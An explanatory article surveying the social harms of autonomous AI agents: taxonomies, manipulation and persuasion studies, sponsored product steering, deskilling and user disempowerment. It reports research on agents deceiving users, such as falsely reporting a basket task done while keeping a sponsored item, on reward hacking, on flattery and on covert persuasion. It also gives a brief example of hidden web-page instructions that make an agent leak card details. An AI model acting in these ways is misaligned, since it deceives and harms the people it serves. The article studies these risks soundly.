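# Social risks of agentic AI: the harms that autonomous agents could cause to individuals and society, and which of them governance frameworks address

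## What is an AI agent, and which of its harms are social?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal someone has given it, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. Agentic AI refers to systems and products built from one or more agents. Most of today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies sell agents for research, programming, customer service, office work and shopping. The social risks of agentic AI are the risks of harm to people, to relations between people and to institutions. They do not include losses an agent may cause the organisation that runs it.

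### One trip, booked twice

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to plan three nights in Lisbon in May for under 600 euros. It replies with text that suggests some airlines, a district to stay in and a rough price. She does everything else herself. She opens the airline's site, notices that the cheap flight lands at midnight, picks another and types in her card number. If the chatbot invented a hotel, she finds out when she looks for it and has lost a few minutes.

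An agent given the same request can also make the booking. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study led by researchers at Google, describes the steps for a simpler task, booking a restaurant, and they also apply to a trip. The agent asks the user about her tastes and timing, checks her calendar for clashes, searches the web and goes over a few options with her. It then fills in and submits the form on the seller's website, which for a trip means spending money. The concern is now that the agent will book a real hotel for the wrong week at a non-refundable rate.

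According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that people therefore have less chance to step in before an agent's failure does damage.

In the trip example, the traveller is the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The company that built the model or the agent is the developer, and the company that uses it or offers it to others, perhaps a booking site, is the deployer. Anyone else the agent affects is a third party, such as the hotel or another guest who wanted the same room.

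Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent, and the definition they choose can affect which harms they study. Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant by its function, which is to plan and act for a user in line with the user's expectations, rather than by what it manages to do. Under this definition, a system that books the wrong week is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. A definition based on capability would exclude such failures.

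### What makes a system more agentic

The damage the booking agent can do depends partly on its action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. An agent that can search fares but cannot pay can waste the traveller's time. With a payment card it can spend all the money in an account, and with access to email it can write to the hotel in the traveller's name.

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent decides how to reach its goal without human approval. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that autonomy depends on how someone configures the system, not on its tools. For example, one agent might ask for approval before every purchase while another with the same payment card buys without asking. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale named after the user's role, running from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. At the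 end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at the checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, proceeded on its own once a user had started it.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree and assess it by four characteristics. They link most harms to the characteristics in combination and only a few to a single one, so some of the pairings of harms with characteristics below are inferences from their definitions.

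Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. A request for "three nights in Lisbon for under 600 euros" does not specify the airline, flight times or refund terms, so the agent chooses them. This makes the agent more likely to cause harm by misreading instructions or by using means that no person chose. Blame is harder to assign when no person chose the means. Users can also lose control over how a task is done. For example, Chan and colleagues describe a system that compiles a literature review from a single query, which spares the user the work of selecting papers but may also leave the user unable to select them.

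Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions change the world with no human in between. When impact is more direct, people are less likely to catch accidents in time, including those that harm third parties. Stein cites agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the damage to tools that allowed irreversible actions.

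Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if its designers had built it to achieve one measurable objective. A goal-directed system can fail by reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way its designers did not intend. In the best-known case, researchers trained a program to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game, and it drove in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Reward hacking harms whatever the measure omits. For example, an agent scored only on finding the lowest fare is not penalised for booking a nine-hour layover, or for making and cancelling a string of reservations at a small hotel's expense.

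Long-term planning is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over time. The more likely harms here are manipulation and damage that appears late. Chan and colleagues point to research on recommendation systems that developers train to raise engagement over long periods. Such systems have an incentive to change what users want, because doing so can raise engagement. Planning also involves instrumental goals, which are sub-goals, such as acquiring money, that help with almost any aim. The evidence for this was thin in 2023. More of one kind of training made a language model express such goals more often, but Chan and colleagues warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

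The four characteristics matter most when they occur together. Chan and colleagues call many factory robots autonomous but not agents. These robots work for long stretches without an operator, but their actions affect only the product in front of them. The booking agent has all four characteristics to some degree.

### Who bears the harm, and how it arises

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) classifies harms by starting from the people affected, from individuals to society as a whole. It covers demeaning portrayals of social groups, unfair distribution of resources, services that work worse for some groups, and damage to relations between people and to social systems. Many lists of AI risks start instead from the ways a system can fail. The paper reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found that such lists often give little help in anticipating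 who or what suffers.

Describing a social risk requires saying who bears the harm (the user, a third party or society) and how it arises (from malfunction, from misuse, or from many agents all working as intended). If an agent booking a Lisbon hotel reserves the wrong week, the malfunction harms its user. If it also sends the hotel forty duplicate reservations, it harms a third party too. A thief misuses an agent by hiding instructions on a web page that make the agent pass on its user's card details. One error can cause both a business loss, such as the booking site's refunds, and a social harm, such as the traveller missing a wedding.

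The remaining case, diffuse harm, is harder to see. It builds up across many people and many actions, and it can arise even when each agent works as intended and no user means any harm. For example, a hundred thousand travellers' agents might each hold five refundable rooms until the last permitted day, because this gets their users the best price. Hotels would be unable to tell how full they are, and people without agents would find nothing to book.

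The Lisbon example is invented, but similar cases exist. Gabriel and colleagues mention software that buys up event tickets for resale, which benefits its owner at the public's expense. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Each decision by such a system can look minor, but together the decisions cause harm. Neither example involves a modern AI agent, however, and Stein describes the large-scale structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical in early 2026. The direct evidence for diffuse harm is therefore weaker than the evidence for accidents or misuse. Diffuse harm is also the hardest to catch by checking individual actions, because it may involve no bad action.

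### How the main taxonomies divide the field

Two further classifications cover AI in general. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Risk Repository*, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that by March 2026 held 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. They sort each risk by its cause and by its subject, and divide the subjects into seven domains and 24 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The *International AI Safety Report* is an assessment by over 100 experts, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

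| Taxonomy | How it divides the field | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | Systemic and delayed harms; collective disempowerment, where power drains away from all humans or gathers in a few hands; harms nobody has identified yet | Plain errors, deliberate misuse and a user's dependence on an agent have no heading |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Alignment, safety and misuse; the user's relationship with the assistant (influence, human-like design, trust, privacy); society (cooperation, access, misinformation, economy, environment) | No chapter on legal responsibility or on concentration of power; no agents without a natural-language interface |
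| Slattery and colleagues | By cause: human or AI, intended or not, before or after deployment. By domain: 24 subdomains, among them fraud, overreliance and power centralisation | No separate record of who bears the harm; inherits the gaps of its 74 sources |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks, namely labour markets and human autonomy | Bias, privacy, environment and copyright, by choice; no section on failures among many agents or on concentration of power |

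Frameworks can classify the same harm differently. Gabriel's scheme puts over-reliance on an agent under the user's relationship with the assistant, MIT's puts it under human-computer interaction, and the *International AI Safety Report* puts it under systemic risks. The meaning of "systemic" also varies. The *Safety Report* uses it for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and notes that the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

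Frameworks for classifying AI risks tend to omit risks that arise from interactions, whether among AI agents or between people and AI, and these omissions matter more than the labels the frameworks use. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the frameworks they collected. They could not attribute about a fifth of the risks they coded to either humans or AI, because the source document was ambiguous or described an interaction between the two. The frameworks rarely had any theory of such interactions, yet agents cause harm through them when a person gives a vague instruction and the agent makes a series of choices in carrying it out. Governance documents have similar gaps. An analysis by the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that multi-agent risks and power centralisation were among the subjects that the fewest documents cover.

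### How widely people use agents, and what the agents can do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skill and suited to general tasks. It also had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things in its environment rather than only converse. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

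The makers disclose little about safety. Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 products that makes 240 entries, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. They found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four products had a system card (a developer's published account of a system's tests and risks) written for the agent itself and not just for the underlying model. Business platforms had the most missing information, at 66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat products. The researchers found all eight facts for Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one each for the agents of Moonshot AI and Manus.

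A company with a blank entry may still have run tests, because the researchers used public documents and did not test the agents themselves. They gave every company four weeks to correct the record, but companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. The most important finding for third parties may be that 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or to anyone else, that they were dealing with an AI. A hotel clerk answering an agent's email, for example, may have no way of knowing that an AI wrote it.

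What an agent can do depends on its tools. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted 177,436 tools that developers made public between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to outside software. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Human checkers agreed with its sorting 81% of the time.

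Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. They still make up only 36% of the tools on offer, so the shift comes from what developers choose to install. Much of it comes from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are hard to govern by permission because an agent can use the same browser to book a flight or download malware, whereas the risks of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency are obvious.

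Most of this activity is still programming. Software and IT tools account for 67% of the tools and about 90% of downloads of servers, the small programs that bundle tools together. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations. Finance is the exception, where the number of published servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures are better evidence of the trend than of the amount of use. A download shows that someone installed a server, not that they used it. Only about a fifth of the servers had download data, and the count misses private tools and the ready-made connections inside products such as ChatGPT. It may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. The share of new servers with signs of AI co-authorship rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Stein expects that counting public tools will stop being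 useful if agents come to build their own as they need them.

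## How can an agent manipulate people?

An agent that books a traveller's trip to Lisbon also influences her, because it chooses which hotels to mention and what to tell her about them. She wants most of this influence, since it saves her from reading a hundred reviews. The worry is influence that works against her interests and that she would reject if she noticed it.

### Where persuasion ends

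Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing their reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), classes it as one kind of persuasion, a term it uses for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Another kind, rational persuasion, offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny, as when an agent recommends a hotel because guests at the cheaper one complain of noise. The agent would be manipulating the user if it warned that only one room was left when forty were free.

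The same study distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong of trying to bypass someone's judgement, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Developers can check a model's output for process harm before release, but they need human subjects to measure outcome harm. The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses outcome harm, and only when that harm is significant.

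Many cases lie in between. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether all influence that is neither counts as manipulation. Suppose the agent lists four true drawbacks of the cheaper hotel and none of the more expensive one, which makes the comparison misleading. Or suppose it puts the more expensive hotel first because people tend to pick the first option, or describes a street's real crime problem in language that frightens the traveller more than the figures justify. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls drawing such lines important and difficult. One practical test is whether the influence would still work if the traveller knew what the agent had done.

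Akbulut and colleagues' definition also requires the influence to be deliberate, which is hard to apply to software. The company that wrote the agent's instructions may have intended the influence, or nobody may have, if training rewarded whatever made users agree.

### Personal data, repeated contact and flattery

A chatbot with a memory can already tailor its arguments to the user. An agent with access to email and calendars could learn much more, such as that a traveller is going to a wedding and cannot change her dates. But the gains from tailoring measured so far are small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave models people's starting opinions and, in some versions, nine demographic and political details. This added 0.43 percentage points to the models' effect on opinion, and no version added more than one point.

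Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, while wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones. The profiles used for tailoring contained much less information than an inbox, so the results are weak evidence of what an agent could do with access to one.

Repeated conversations seem to do more than personal information to change how competent, useful and close a model feels to people. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found this in *Tailored to you*, a trial in which 992 people talked with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a profile drawn from a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third. The trial did not test whether anyone could use feelings of closeness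 to steer people.

Flattery is the best documented of the three. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on users' ratings therefore have a reason to keep the flattery. It is debatable whether flattery counts as manipulation, because it may not be part of anyone's plan, but it does win people's agreement without giving them reasons.

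A chatbot can also manipulate people in these ways, but an agent can act as well as talk. After telling the traveller that a nine-hour layover is sensible, a flattering agent may also buy the ticket.

### Many claims, some of them false

In the largest study of how language models change minds, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Storytelling, moral appeals and other techniques from persuasion research moved opinion less than facts did.

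When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate also fell, from 78% under other instructions to 62%. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. Each conversation under those settings contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

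The false claims were probably a by-product, not the cause of the effect. Instructing one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People seem to be persuaded by the sheer number of claims. The most effective technique is therefore close to manipulation, because it looks like giving reasons, but hardly anyone can check 22 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes.

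Listeners also seem bad at noticing falsehoods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the speaker had lied. In the study, models including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o competed with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the questions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. When the researchers limited the models to human typing speed and message length, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

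These opinion changes partly fade. A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In the contest with human persuaders, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

### From opinions to actions

People using an agent mostly make choices, and a change in their opinions predicts those choices poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, then asked them to consider signing real petitions under their own names. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

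Supplying facts about the issue was the best method for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models mostly got people to act on views they already held.

The effect was also strong but short-lived in a test with money. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the donated share by 21 percentage points over a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 points. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

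Only the Google DeepMind study deals with manipulation by name. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, split an imaginary sum between two investment funds or chose between two health supplements. One group then read cards that argued for one side. A second group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. A third talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. Afterwards participants could commit some of their bonus pay. The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. Its first three rows cover only people who started out on the side opposite the one being promoted.

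| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched sides on a public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated bonus pay to a policy cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested bonus pay in the chosen funds | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Spent bonus pay on trying the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

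The model had its largest effects in finance, the only area where it reliably changed what people did with their money. In health, the version with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two countries.

More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. In the policy conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but people changed their minds about equally often with or without it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind. A developer that counts manipulative phrases therefore measures process harm but learns little about outcomes.

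The table does not isolate manipulation either. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a good argument can change a mind as well as a bad one can. They also measured it immediately after the conversation, using invented funds and supplements.

### When sellers pay the provider

A provider has a conflict of interest when it earns money from the sellers its agent chooses between. Human travel agents who work on commission have the same conflict, but one AI company's instruction can affect the advice that millions of people receive.

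The advertising that companies have publicly described so far is fairly cautious. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), official documents mostly describe clearly labelled sponsored units. ChatGPT may show them below its answers to users on its Free and Go plans, and Google may show them above, below or within its AI Overviews. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes, however, that Google uses both the query and the generated answer to serve these ads, and that Microsoft uses signals from conversations. A model that better understands what a user needs can both give better advice and supply better information for matching ads.

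Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen if an AI assistant's advice promoted sponsored products. They asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose from a catalogue of about 5,500 books, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked with a shopping assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

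On the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. When the assistant merely listed sponsored books first, the figure was 26.8%, which was not reliably different. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance, it was still 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. An assistant told to hide its intent was less effective, at 40.7%, but only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias. Results did not differ reliably among the five models.

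The assistants' most effective method seems to have been giving information selectively. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant attached warnings to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. The assistants rarely made up facts. They praised the sponsored books in almost every conversation, so the study could not measure how much the praise contributed.

These figures don't show that participants ended up worse off. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants who had talked with a persuading assistant were as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. Most of these choices therefore held up under the test of whether influence still works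 once people know about it. Real sellers, however, have more reason to pay for promotion when their products would not win on merit. On the other hand, instructing an assistant to push products goes well beyond the labelled advertising that companies document.

Users may be able to defend themselves with a short instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding roughly two dozen words to the user's request removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested, except for harmful sponsored products. The defence also depends on the user suspecting a bias and reading the answer, which is less likely once she has handed over the whole task.

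### Control over what the user sees

Manipulation by an agent can be harder to notice than manipulation by a chatbot, because the user may not see the options the agent rejected. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user can look at other hotels' pages before she books. An agent that does the booking may show her only two finalists, or just a receipt, which leaves her little or nothing to compare.

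An agent can begin to steer people through its choice of questions. If it asks a traveller about breakfast but never about noise, the hotel with the good breakfast will look like the right choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of influence, but it uses simulated shoppers, so it has no evidence about how people respond.

An agent can also manipulate a user through its actions. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for deception by agents, includes a task in which the user asks an agent to move every item rated below 4.2 from an Amazon basket to a wish list. One of the items is a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. If the agent leaves the umbrella in the basket and reports that the job is done, it has given the user no argument to resist. She can discover the problem only by checking the basket, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

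Other companies can influence the agent without the provider's help. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites research in which shopping agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that speed had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A platform that controls the order of offers could exploit this bias, and the user would see only the result.

### A small shift among many users

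Suppose 10 million travellers ask the same agent for a hotel, and 30% of them would choose a certain chain if the agent were neutral. A slight bias in the agent's wording raises this to 32%, which changes 200,000 choices. If the chain pays the agent's provider 20 euros a booking, the provider earns an extra 4 million euros.

Of the 3.2 million travellers who booked the chain, 3 million would have booked it anyway, assuming the bias put nobody off. The chance that the bias changed a given traveller's decision is therefore one in sixteen. She cannot repeat the decision with a neutral agent, so she could never show that anyone had manipulated her.

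Only a comparison of groups would reveal the shift. An investigator would need more than 8,000 users of the biased agent and as many users of a neutral one to have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference. Unusually for a diffuse harm, the provider could measure it easily, but it has a financial reason not to publish the result. Outsiders would have to recruit the users or obtain the provider's records.

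### Do the effects survive outside the laboratory?

Participants in the experiments above were paid to take part in the conversation. In ordinary life people ignore messages, talk about other things and hear rival views, so the effects may be smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this doubt about their own 2025 results, since it is unclear how many people would discuss politics at length with a chatbot without being paid.

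In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built a general-purpose chatbot on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

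Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their views shifted no more. A passing mention seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were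 slightly less willing to keep using it.

The objection is largely right about hidden political persuasion by a chatbot. The trial has limits, since participants knew it might expose them to persuasion and the researchers kept the chatbot's instruction mild to avoid suspicion. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it. Influence worked better when the conversation was already on the right subject. When Velez and colleagues paid the same people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

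When someone asks an agent to find a hotel, she has already raised the subject, and the agent's search filters out many of the rival messages that would weaken its influence. Commercial steering may therefore weaken less outside the laboratory than political persuasion does, but this is an inference rather than a finding. People may also examine an agent's suggestions more carefully when they are spending their own money, which would reduce its influence. Salvi and colleagues tested one shopping session and one cheap kind of product, and they leave open whether the effect would grow as buyers came to trust the agent or fade as they became suspicious.

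## What does relying on an agent do to a person's skills and choices?

Someone who has an agent plan and book all her trips may change in three separate ways, even if the agent never tries to influence her. She may lose skills she no longer uses, such as comparing fares. She may stop checking the agent's work and let it pay for an itinerary she hasn't read. She may also start letting it settle questions of value or relationships, such as whether to go to a wedding. Most of the evidence comes from studies of chatbots and of software that helps with a single task, because researchers have only begun to study people who use agents.

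### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of its original level, though Bengio and colleagues describe this as a 6% drop.

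The Polish researchers compared two periods without random assignment, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in those three periods. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and showed no reliable change without it, though three of them did 25 procedures or fewer in the last period. Although the two studies counted different growths, the Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely among experienced doctors, but a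 smaller one is possible.

Performance can also fall within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems and provided some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of these problems and the others solved 77%. The gap was wider in the first experiment, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rules may have left more weak participants in the AI group.

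Most people with access to the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the lower score, although the groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand.

A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions, so the participants more likely missed some practice or became less willing to try. In the first experiment, those who had had help also skipped more problems. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind and concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. It also cites one experiment that found no later loss and another in which an AI tutor that guided pupils largely avoided the harm.

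### Ceasing to check

People can keep a skill and still not use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable so far. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

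In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people who knew Python six small coding tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code that passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden fault. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it or question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. When they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed one.

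An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent's previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between, though these numbers are small. The share of faults participants caught also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results, though practice may explain part of the improvement. People who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding faults than people who rarely did.

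Checking an AI system's work less can be sensible when little is at stake. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and several of them checked less on purpose. Others noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less. One said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Anthropic found a similar shift among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, but they can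 only catch the problems they can see.

### Letting an agent settle personal questions

A traveller can check a fare against the airline's website, but she has no similar way to check advice on whether to forgive her brother. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, looked for people handing over such judgements in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers had a Claude model rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user.

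Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. The rate for moderate and severe cases of all three kinds of disempowerment combined was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% in those about software development.

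In one pattern, users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude gave them exact wording and advice on when to send it, and they appeared to use the text almost unchanged. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later returned and expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when a user showed signs of having acted against her values or taken on judgements that were not her own, but stayed above average when she had adopted a false belief. A developer that trains on ratings would therefore get some warning about messages users regret, but very little about false beliefs. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, and the kind of user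 who leaves ratings may have changed. They studied only one company's chatbot, and because they examined each conversation in isolation, they could not tell what most users did afterwards.

Experiments on flattery give better evidence of cause. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports one in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering model. After eight rounds, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They were also more willing to use the model again, but they stated this intention after a single conversation, and dependence takes longer to develop.

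*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for four weeks while varying how strongly a model sought a relationship with them. Users' sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month with every version of the model, and faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. But attachment was greatest with a moderately relationship-seeking model.

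Few users seem to become dependent. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, or about a million people based on their figure for total users. Some studies of companion chatbots link heavy use to loneliness, while others find less loneliness or no effect. Some users may also have been lonely before they turned to a chatbot. One user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

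### From chores to judgements

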